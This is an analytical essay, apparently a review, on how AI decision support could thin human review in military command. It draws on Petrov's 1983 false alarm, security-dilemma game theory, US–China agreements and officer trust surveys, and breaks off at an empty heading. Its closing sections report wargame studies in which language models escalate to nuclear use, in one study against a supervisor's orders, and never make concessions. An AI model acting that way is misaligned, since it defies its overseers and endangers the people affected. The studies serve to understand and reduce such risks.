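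Hopkins is harsher in *The limits of normal accident theory*, arguing that the theory covers only a very small class of accidents, defines its concepts poorly and has little use for policy. The debate about aircraft carriers shows how vague the concepts are. Some researchers have presented carriers as complex, tightly coupled and safe. Dulac and colleagues reply that carriers are less complex and less tightly coupled than that, since in peacetime they can delay or divert aircraft. They may well be right, but if people classify systems after looking at their safety records, no safe system can count as evidence against Perrow's theory.

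Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Designers can instead simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which gives the controllers time to correct a mistake. An hour's delay before a strike that isn't urgent might do more good than a third signature. An army can test this by planting errors, whether or not Perrow was right about accidents in general.

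### What Stanislav Petrov did

Johnson expects fewer officers to push back against bad decisions as mission command erodes. His example of an officer who did push back is Stanislav Petrov, whom he describes as a Soviet air force lieutenant who "overrode a nuclear launch directive" from an automated warning system in 1983. Petrov was actually a lieutenant colonel, and he rejected a warning of an American attack, not an order to launch.

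Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch, then four more, and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), based on an interview with him, says that he telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (Shuster, 2017) also says that he told his commanders the alarm was false. Accounts that say he reported nothing are right only in that he did not pass the warning on as real. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the glare of missile engines.

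It is less clear that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. At least three levels of command above his would have assessed the warning, and Soviet forces had prepared mainly to retaliate after nuclear explosions on their own soil. Petrov believed that if he had confirmed the attack, "nobody would have said a word against it". If he was right, the levels above him would have relied on his judgment, much as the second officer relies on the first.

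### What made dissent possible

According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Petrov's centre had to validate the satellites' warnings before forwarding them, so he could reject one as part of his job. The BBC nevertheless calls his decision to do so a breach of instructions, because the protocol required him to rely on the computer's readings.

Petrov also had reasons for doubt that didn't come from the computer. He had learned to expect a massive American attack, and five missiles seemed far too few. Radar operators told him they had seen nothing. Having helped to design and install the facility, he knew that an alert had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was suspicious of one that had come through so strongly. The satellite system was new, and he didn't completely trust it, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017).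 He thought his civilian education mattered too, since his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders.

Even so, he put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50, which wasn't enough to decide what to do. He told Shuster that he didn't want to be "the one responsible for starting a third world war", which is a judgment about which mistake would be worse.

Petrov's case had little to do with mission command. He served in a rigidly hierarchical force, and nobody had given him an aim and left him to choose the method. His case is better evidence for giving a knowledgeable officer an explicit duty to check and a second source to check against.

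Officers would probably find it harder to disagree with a more reliable warning system. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and the system never misses one. If it raises a false alarm one night in 100, an alarm has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, and the crew will have seen many false ones. If engineers cut false alarms to one night in 10,000, the chance that an alarm is real rises to 1 in 11. Ten alarms in eleven are still false, but an officer on duty every night would wait 27 years, on average, to see a false alarm, and so would have no experience of doubting one.

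Better software might also combine the satellite and radar data into one score. In 1983 this could have prevented the alarm, since the radars detected nothing. But if the combined score were wrong, the officer would have no separate radar crew to ask.

An officer who dissents also risks punishment. Petrov received a reprimand, officially for mistakes in his logbook, but he believed investigators wanted to blame him for the faults of a system that had been rushed into service. A modern system would log every click, giving such investigators far more records to search for mistakes.

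## First-mover pressure and the security dilemma

An officer who doubts a warning, as Petrov did, needs time to check it, but a government that fears a faster enemy has a reason to cut that time. Johnson's geopolitical factors include two sources of this fear, first-mover pressure and the security dilemma. He gives them only a few lines, but other writers explain in more detail how they might affect a headquarters.

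### Adopting first, striking first and arms races

First-mover pressure is the belief that adopting a technology or acting first brings a lasting advantage. It can drive a government's decisions even if the belief is false.

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a country, where putting bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Britain once needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, so Germany had reason to worry whatever the British intended.

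First-mover pressure and the security dilemma can each occur without the other. A government that plans to conquer its neighbour may rush to adopt AI without seeking safety. Two cautious governments may frighten each other by buying ordinary tanks, even if neither feels it has to buy them first.

A side has a first-strike advantage when, given the forces both sides already have, it would do better by attacking than by waiting to be attacked. A navy could gain a lot from being the first to adopt mine-finding software and still have no reason to fire first in a crisis.

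An arms race, as most scholars use the term, requires a rapid rise in military spending or forces. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies Michael Wallace's definition, in which competition between states pushes spending up by more than 10 per cent a year, against a historical average of 4 to 5 per cent. Military AI fell far short of that. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1 per cent, and described an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. But spending is a poor measure of competition to cut human review, because cutting review saves money.

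### Jervis on offence and defence

Jervis argued that the severity of a security dilemma depends on two conditions. One is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Suppose a state adds $100 million of forces and its neighbour needs only $50 million of defences to feel as safe as before. If the first state can then respond with $25 million, and each later response is also half the size of the last, the additions soon become trivial, but they keep growing if every $100 million requires a response of $120 million.

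The other condition is whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, peaceful states can buy only defensive forces and recognise one another by that choice. They also get a warning when another state starts buying offensive forces. For example, most delegations at the disarmament conferences between the world wars agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful for attack.

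The two conditions produce four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States can't tell offence from defence** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel safe |
| **States can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous of these situations. Leaders mistakenly believed that attackers would win quickly, and that belief was enough to create danger because each side felt pressure to move first once war seemed likely. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence the advantage. Jervis thinks that if leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

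Understanding the security dilemma can lead people to mistake an aggressor for a state acting out of fear. Jervis thinks the British made this mistake with Hitler.

### What a rival can see of human review

AI decision support does poorly on the second condition because software that finds missile launchers to help an army stop an attack will also find them for a surprise attack. The map and rankings would look the same either way.

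Decision support's effect on the balance between offence and defence is less clear. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) describes how AI could favour either one where nuclear forces are concerned. Software that tracks mobile launchers could make their owner afraid of losing them, and so more willing to fire early. But an attacker would have to track launchers across a whole country, send the data to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. Software that recognises an enemy launch sooner could also help the defender by giving leaders more time to think. Decision support therefore belongs in the top row of the table, but its column probably depends on how it is used.

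Human review is even harder for a rival to observe. The statesmen Jervis described could watch one another build battleships, which took years. A commander can cut review from ten minutes per target to ten seconds with a single order, and an outsider would see the same building, screens and officers. An inspector in the room would learn little more, since the officers could work slowly until the visit ended. Jervis thought inspection could ease the dilemma when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to, but he was thinking of weapons an inspector could find.

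Cutting review also differs from building a battleship because it endangers the state that does it. Hurried officers will approve more strikes on civilians, on their own troops, and on targets that bring another country into the war. Whether rivals can hope to both keep review depends on how much these strikes harm the state compared with how much speed helps it.

### A game with two states

Suppose that states A and B each choose whether to keep careful human review or cut it. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first:

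| | B keeps review | B cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A cuts review** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A state that cuts review alone gains speed over its rival but makes enough mistakes to end up worse off than if both had kept it. The slower state does worst of all. Let *p* be the probability that B keeps review. Then A can expect

4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from keeping review, and

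3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from cutting it.

A does better by keeping review when *p*, the probability it assigns to B keeping review, is above 0.5. If *p* is 0.4, A should cut review, for an expected payoff of 2.4 instead of 2.2. If *p* is 0.6, A should keep it, for 2.8 instead of 2.6. Reassuring A that B will keep review can therefore change A's choice even if neither side's weapons change.

Jervis uses the Stag Hunt, a game from Rousseau with the same order of preferences. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, yet a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase the rabbit. If he voices his doubt, the others have more reason to leave too.

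A can also make it safer to keep review without learning anything about B. Jervis argues that states that can survive a surprise attack don't have to react to the first sign of danger. Suppose A spreads out its headquarters and protects its aircraft, so that being the slower side is worth 1.5 instead of 1. Keeping review is then the better choice whenever the chance that B keeps it is more than one-third.

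Now go back to the original table but raise the lone cutter's payoff from 3 to 5, because speed wins wars and the extra mistakes matter little. Cutting gives A an expected

5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*,

which is always one point more than keeping. B reasons in the same way, so both cut review and get 2, although they could have had 4. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and reassurance alone can't solve it. If B proves that it will keep review, A gains even more by cutting.

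A penalty could help, but someone would have to detect the offence. The penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 1 to outweigh the one-point advantage. If outsiders detect only one case in ten, the penalty must be more than 10, which is twice the best result in the game.

Reassuring A gets harder as the payoff for cutting review alone rises. At a payoff of 3.5, A prefers to keep review only if it is more than 67 per cent sure that B will keep it too. At 3.9, A has to be about 91 per cent sure. At 4 or above, reassurance no longer helps, because A has no reason to prefer review even if it is certain of B.

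Disagreements about military competition in AI are therefore partly about which game the states are playing. Someone who puts the payoff near 3 will want talks and exchanges of information, while someone who puts it near 5 will think them naive. Both may be right, but about different tasks. Cutting review may well be worthwhile when a missile is seconds from hitting a ship, but not when the target is a bridge that will still be there tomorrow.

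The two governments may also disagree about the payoff. If A believes it is 3 and B believes it is 5, B will cut its review. Once A realises this, A will cut its review too, because 2 is better than 1. One government overestimating the benefit of speed is enough to make both cut their review.

Planners can get the answer wrong by leaving out an option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, but not if neither did. Planners make the same omission when they assume in a staff paper on AI that the rival has already cut human review, because they leave out the possibility that both sides keep it.

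### Horowitz's earlier argument about speed

Johnson cites "When Speed Kills", Horowitz's 2019 article on autonomous weapons. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on the same subject, says that he focused on how these weapons may act faster and may leave people with less control.

According to Grauer (2020) in *Article Review 137*, Horowitz argued that uncertainty about autonomous weapons could start an arms race if fear of rivals outweighs officers' reluctance to use unproven systems. Governments don't know how well these weapons will work, or how far their rivals have got, because civilian AI research can also serve military purposes. In a crisis, the weapons' speed might tempt a government to strike first, but a leader who doesn't know how the enemy's weapons will respond, or whether their own will work, might hold back. Horowitz therefore expected little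 disruption of peacetime stability in the short term but was less sure about the long term.

His 2026 article extends the worry to leaders and their command systems. A government might fear losing a conventional war so quickly that it has no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then let commanders launch them without further permission, or plan to launch as soon as it detects an attack. NTI's *Risky Business* also reports Horowitz's warning that a military fighting at machine speed can lose faster as well as win faster.

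*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes the possible result as an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates more just to keep up. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if rivals' machines could "make decisions faster, even if they're bad". Financial markets have already had a similar problem, with automated trading in milliseconds contributing to sudden crashes. Regulators now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but states at war have no equivalent regulator.

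### Does rivalry make governments seek speed?

The argument is that rivalry makes governments want faster decisions, so they acquire software that speeds them up, and the faster pace leaves less time for human review.

American officials say openly that they want to decide faster than their enemies. In March 2026, less than two weeks into the Iran war, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI was helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy had already made rapid adoption a priority, and the Pentagon has backed that priority with funding for Maven, Thunderforge and newer agent-based targeting tools.

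Chinese leaders have similar aims. In late July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that the armed forces should "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). A month later Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who runs the army's engineering university, was more specific in the journal *China Military Science*. Zhu wanted algorithms to draw up the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, so that China's forces could stay ahead of the adversary, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*). One general's article doesn't show that China has fielded such a system, however, and China keeps its military programmes secret.

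Russia is harder to judge. Horowitz's examples are Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Vladimir Putin described in 2018, and the Soviet Perimeter system. Accounts of Perimeter differ, but most say that if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. These cases suggest that a government may give up some control if it fears losing its ability to retaliate. But neither system is a recent decision-support programme, and the examples don't show Russian staffs using AI to choose targets faster.

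It is also hard to show that foreign rivalry is the main reason for adopting AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, offers a domestic explanation for China's adoption. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top military leaders with substantial operational experience. Only one of the six members Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 remains. Lim thinks Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines will make up for their absence. If so, China might want the same software even if the United States were no threat.

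Domestic pressure can also cause the haste that people attribute to rivalry. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, the Pentagon ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a rush to meet a funding deadline.

### Does speed make review thinner?

The last link has the least direct evidence, because armed forces don't publish how long officers spend on each target. O'Connor reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, or roughly 400 a day after the first day. The 20 reviewers assumed earlier, each working 12 hours a day, would have had about 14 minutes per target on the first day and 36 minutes afterwards. If they rejected one proposed target for every one struck, they would have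 had half as long.

How often a force strikes doesn't determine how carefully it reviews each strike. It could use the time that software saves for longer reviews, but a government that fears a faster rival will be reluctant to do so, and in Iran the software supported a very large number of strikes.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. A lawful strike might still offend a country whose help the government needs to end the war. No fixed rule settles whether a strike is wise, so the policy review is probably harder to speed up than the legal review, and easier to skip. Summers wants governments to redesign oversight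 and agree now on which judgments must be left to humans. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* also argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

China's official position is that commanders will keep the final decision. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles from the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, and found that the number containing this claim rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number of articles about AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, but more slowly, so articles containing the claim went from about 47 to 61 for every thousand about AI. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the newspaper also warned about AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases.

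These articles show what the institution is willing to promise in public. As Lim says, they don't show what officers believe or how a headquarters works. Johnson cites researchers writing in the same newspaper who expected machines to take over human observation, judgment and action. An American planner who reads both kinds of article can't tell how much human review China would keep in a war. A Chinese planner who reads American promises that commanders will make the final decision has the same problem.

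### Why the pressure may be weaker than it looks

Horowitz points out that armed forces want their systems to work, and that the difficulty of testing AI has slowed its adoption in the US military. That objection weakened when the number of Maven users doubled between January and September 2026. Armed forces also tolerate more danger than the argument implies. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* notes that accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 US service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Still, a military can buy software quickly without giving up review quickly. Horowitz expects some conflict between officers who distrust unproven systems and governments that want them sooner.

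A second objection is that late adopters can copy. Grauer considers it unlikely that any one state will monopolize the new military technologies, and even less likely that it could maintain a monopoly. Suppose that in the game a state gets 5 points for cutting review alone, but its rival notices and copies it within a year, after which both get 2 points a year. The first state gets 7 points over two years, but each state would get 8 if both kept review. Cutting first is then worthwhile only if the state expects to need its lead at once. But a rival can't copy a change it hasn't noticed, so the secrecy that makes reassurance difficult also lets a state that cuts review alone keep its advantage for longer.

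Leaders also value control, and they generally don't want a machine to decide how far a war escalates. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. In 2016, when the United States was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear-capable bombers said he liked having "the man in the loop". This desire for control is probably the best reason to doubt that states will automate their most important decisions.

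A leader's desire for control is a weaker reason to expect careful review lower in the chain of command. A leader who distrusts generals may want a personal veto over nuclear weapons but also prefer software to officers who might disobey or argue. Xi could keep that veto while staff at a regional headquarters approved targets in seconds.

If states are in the Stag Hunt, some reassurance is worth trying even though nobody can fully verify it. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Under it, governments would share information about military systems that use machine learning. Jervis recommends breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that each side loses little if the other cheats. Two governments could begin by explaining how an AI-related accident happened, which reveals less than opening a targeting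 centre to inspectors.

### Striking faster and winning

The Iran war has prompted a more basic objection, that speed may achieve less than its advocates suppose. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told Newsweek in November 2026 that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said the targeting systems produce as many potentially valuable targets as possible but don't address whether hitting more of them sooner will achieve the war's aim. He thinks focusing on the number of targets struck has made a meaningful victory harder to secure.

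The course of the war partly supports this criticism. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz. Axios's sources said Cooper had told the White House by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) also concludes that air power failed against Iran even with AI's help.

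A force can be fast without gaining much. Suppose an air force has 20,000 targets on its list. At 1,000 a day it finishes in 20 days, and at 250 a day in 80. The 60 days saved matter a great deal if the targets are launchers that would otherwise keep firing, but much less if they are empty barracks and the enemy government intends to fight on without them.

The war isn't proof that speed was useless, because nobody knows how a slower campaign would have gone. Iran might have fired many more missiles in the first week. The aims may also have been impossible to achieve by bombing at any pace, in which case the people who chose those aims are at fault. Former officials told Newsweek that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do. And a war against a much weaker air force is little guide to one between the United States and China, where either side might lose ships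 or satellites in the first hour.

For campaigns like this one, though, the evidence suggests that the payoff to the only side that cuts review is closer to 3 than to 5. The United States was far faster than its opponent and still did not get the result it wanted. That should make careful review look like less of a disadvantage, but only to governments that draw the same lesson. A Chinese planner might pay more attention to the thousand targets struck on the first day than to the eight months that followed. Before 1914, Europe's generals similarly studied Bismarck's quick victories and expected the next war to be as short.

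## Differing attitudes to ethics, risk and escalation

American and Chinese planners can draw opposite lessons from the same war partly because they weigh risks differently. Johnson's last group of factors covers such differences over ethics, risk, escalation and deterrence (discouraging an attack by threatening the attacker with losses greater than any gain). He adds that the software may not match anyone's values.

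He mostly raises this problem through questions, such as when a state should stop escalating and seek peace, and what happens if its allies disagree. But he describes one system where it could easily arise, a "digital triage assistant" that a NATO command was developing with a team at Johns Hopkins University. After an attack with many casualties, it would help decide whom to treat first. Estimating a patient's chance of survival is a prediction, but deciding how much scarce blood to give someone who will probably die is a judgment. If two armies that would decide this differently use the same software, at least one of them will be following a judgment it doesn't share.

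### One warning, two rules

Suppose shared software warns two allies that an adversary's missile brigades have left their bases and estimates a 30% chance of an attack within a day.

One ally is within range of the missiles. Its government thinks being caught unprepared would be four times as bad as a needless alert, so by the same arithmetic as for the launcher, it should act on any probability above 0.20. It scatters its aircraft and readies its own missiles. The other ally is an ocean away and mainly fears provoking a war. It considers a needless alert four times as bad as a late one, so its threshold is 0.80, and it asks for another satellite pass.

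Both governments have a human in the loop, and neither has misread the software. They agree on the prediction and differ only in judgment.

The adversary, which was only holding an exercise, now sees the nearer ally's aircraft scatter. Suppose it had thought there was a 2 per cent chance that this ally was planning to attack, and that any attack would begin with scattering the aircraft. If *f* is the chance that the ally would scatter them without planning an attack, the probability of an attack is now

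0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98*f*).

The value of *f* depends on the ally's rule, which the adversary doesn't know:

| Rule the adversary assumes | Chance of scattering with no attack planned | Probability of attack after scattering |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the warning | 20% | 9% |
| Check the warning first | 2% | 51% |
| Either rule, equally likely | 11% | 16% |

An adversary that wrongly assumes the ally checks first will therefore estimate the chance of an attack at about 50 per cent, when the correct figure is 9 per cent. It may then actually ready its missiles, which will raise the score on the allies' screens.

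The allies could reduce this danger by announcing their rule, but an adversary that knew the threshold could try to keep its preparations just below it. Johnson also points out that nuclear deterrence depends partly on keeping the enemy guessing.

The software can also hide the disagreement from the allies. If the warning turns red at the nearer ally's threshold of 0.20, officers in the distant country may act on their ally's judgment while believing they have only accepted a prediction.

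### Allies with the same map

In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg predicts that AI will make such disagreements harder to resolve. He argues that alliances decide by negotiation and compromise, and that faster warfare leaves less time for both. Leaders may also distrust an AI recommendation that nobody can explain, and an enemy could use AI to spread false information that makes allies doubt one another's promises. He expects temporary coalitions to suffer more than NATO, which has treaties and established procedures.

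NATO struggles to meet short deadlines because it decides by consensus among 32 governments. If each has a 98 per cent chance of answering within an hour, independently of the others, the chance that all 32 will do so is only about 52 per cent. An alliance can avoid this delay by authorising commanders in advance, but its members must first agree on what would justify acting.

Public opinion may limit what allied governments can agree to. Lin-Greenberg cites a survey in which 74 per cent of South Koreans and 72 per cent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. South Korea and Germany together hosted more than 60,000 US troops, and he suggests either government might object to an ally using such weapons from its territory. The survey didn't cover decision-support systems, though he notes that the public often confuses autonomous weapons with AI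 in general.

He also worried that allies would be unable or unwilling to share data, and that those without AI would have less to contribute. NATO's adoption of its own version of Maven should ease both problems. But it does not align the allies' thresholds, and a shared map could make their differences easier to overlook.

### What American officers say they trust

Lin-Greenberg's argument is about governments. Evidence about the officers who would use these systems comes mainly from surveys. The most detailed is an experiment by Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College, who surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026).

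He used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented examples whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Officers read about nine AI systems in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied nine features, including the system's precision, its autonomy, the number of civilians killed and the number of soldiers saved. The officers rated their trust in each system on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1:

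| Feature of the system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |

Civilian deaths affected trust the most. Going from the fewest to the most lowered it by 0.31, more than three times the effect of full autonomy. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China, Russia or a friendly country also used the technology made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against the idea that rivalry makes officers trust AI more. But every description already involved a war with a peer adversary, so the experiment couldn't measure officers' trust outside such a war.

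Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad, but the survey is weak evidence for that. The officers read that Army forces had adopted "a new AI-enabled military technology", which sounds more like a drone than a system that advises a president. They were also told how many people the system had killed and saved, which an officer deciding whether to act on a warning can't know. The survey is therefore better evidence of which outcomes these officers would accept than of whose advice they would take.

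Information about acceptable outcomes is still useful in itself for Johnson's argument. The officers held similar ranks in the same armed forces, but they disagreed about which outcomes and risks were acceptable. One would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Another wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. A third wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

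Lushenko found only limited differences between ranks, which he attributes to a strong professional culture. Because he deliberately surveyed senior officers, his results are only weak evidence of what lieutenants think. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) questioned the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. According to Lushenko, they found that military respondents distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room.

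Evidence from other countries is harder to compare. Lushenko cites research by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers weighed largely the same factors as the American officers he studied. His *Trust but verify*, published by Brookings, describes studies of Australian and Korean soldiers as more descriptive than experimental. Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country experiment included China and Russia but tested the public, not officers. Even the British result doesn't show that British and American officers would respond alike to a warning of 0.30, because two armies could weigh the same factors and still set different thresholds.

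Attitudes also do not always predict behaviour. In the West Point experiment, cadets' views of AI had no detectable effect on whether they followed wrong advice.

Differences between individual leaders may matter as much as those between countries. Johnson's *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026) argues that flexible leaders who think in probabilities ("foxes") will treat a machine's advice differently from those committed to a doctrine ("hedgehogs"). If he is right, an adversary that has learned how one president responds to warnings may have to start again when an election brings in a new one.

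### Chinese writing on human control

Outsiders know about Chinese officers' attitudes largely from published military writing, which is a much weaker source than a survey. Even the *PLA Daily* researchers who expected machines to take over from people stressed training and how people and machines work together. A more recent warning in the newspaper about models that flatter their users also suggests that Chinese military writers share some Western worries about trusting AI too much.

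Even if the United States and China both sincerely promise that humans will decide, they may disagree about which humans. American doctrine values the judgment of junior leaders, at least on paper. If Xi distrusts his commanders, as Lim argues, a Chinese promise of human control could mean control by the top leadership, with software helping to ensure that everyone else obeys.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

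The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a political statement, not a treaty, and had no provision for inspection. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

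Presidents Trump and Xi have since gone further, at least in words. In September 2026, their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). On 20 November, after the two leaders met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

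Bessent told CNBC that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. Bessent neither repeated nor withdrew the 2024 statement in his remarks, so the nuclear understanding presumably still stands, alongside a broader, vaguer one.

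The new wording covers more kinds of decision but sets a weaker requirement. A person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and Bessent didn't define a "major" action. A campaign of 1,000 strikes in a day is surely major, but a government could argue that none of the individual strikes is. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

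Even full compliance would not solve the problem of the two allies, since both had a person making the decision. The incident channel could help more, because a government that has scattered its aircraft could use it to explain why, though the other side would still have to believe the explanation.

### Language models in invented wars

Language models have tendencies of their own, which may differ from those of both allies. Researchers have studied these tendencies mainly by having models play national leaders in invented crises.

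In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five AI models of the time controlled invented nations that could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all the models escalated to some extent, often suddenly and unpredictably. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A later study of 12 models reported similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

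Most of these experiments did not compare models with people, but Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same US–China crisis, without nuclear options, to language models and national security experts. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed. All these models are now old, so the two 2024 papers are mainly useful as a history of the concern.

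### Payne's nuclear crises

In the best-known recent experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. Payne ranked the 30 possible actions on an escalation ladder, from complete surrender (−95) to all-out nuclear war (1,000), but showed the models only descriptions of the actions. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent wasn't told.

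In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached 450, the level at which Payne counts the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. He counted how often each model reached the higher levels:

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or beyond (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or beyond (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
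| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself as two, so 7 per cent is a single case. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the accident rule raised a lower choice to 1,000.

The 95 per cent figure may include games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. A side that went straight to threatening a strategic attack scored 850 and so counted as having passed 450, even if it had not fired anything. In one game Claude described that step as "staying below actual nuclear use".

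Two other results are probably more relevant to giving advice. The first is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it passed 450 on 17 per cent of the sides it played and lost every game against another model. With one, it always passed 450 and won 75 per cent. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. But a staff that tested a model only on problems without deadlines could easily misjudge how it would respond in a crisis.

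The second is that no model ever made a concession, even when it was losing, although the ladder had eight options for doing so, from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest step the models took was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions. If a planning assistant had the same tendency, its drafts might never include an offer that could end the crisis.

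Some of this aggression came from the script, because in certain scenarios the model was told that it was a rising power, that the opportunity might not come again and that it must press its advantage. Payne also had no human players, so he compared the models with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Those leaders feared causing actual deaths, which players in a game would not, so human players might also have taken more risks.

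### The same question five times

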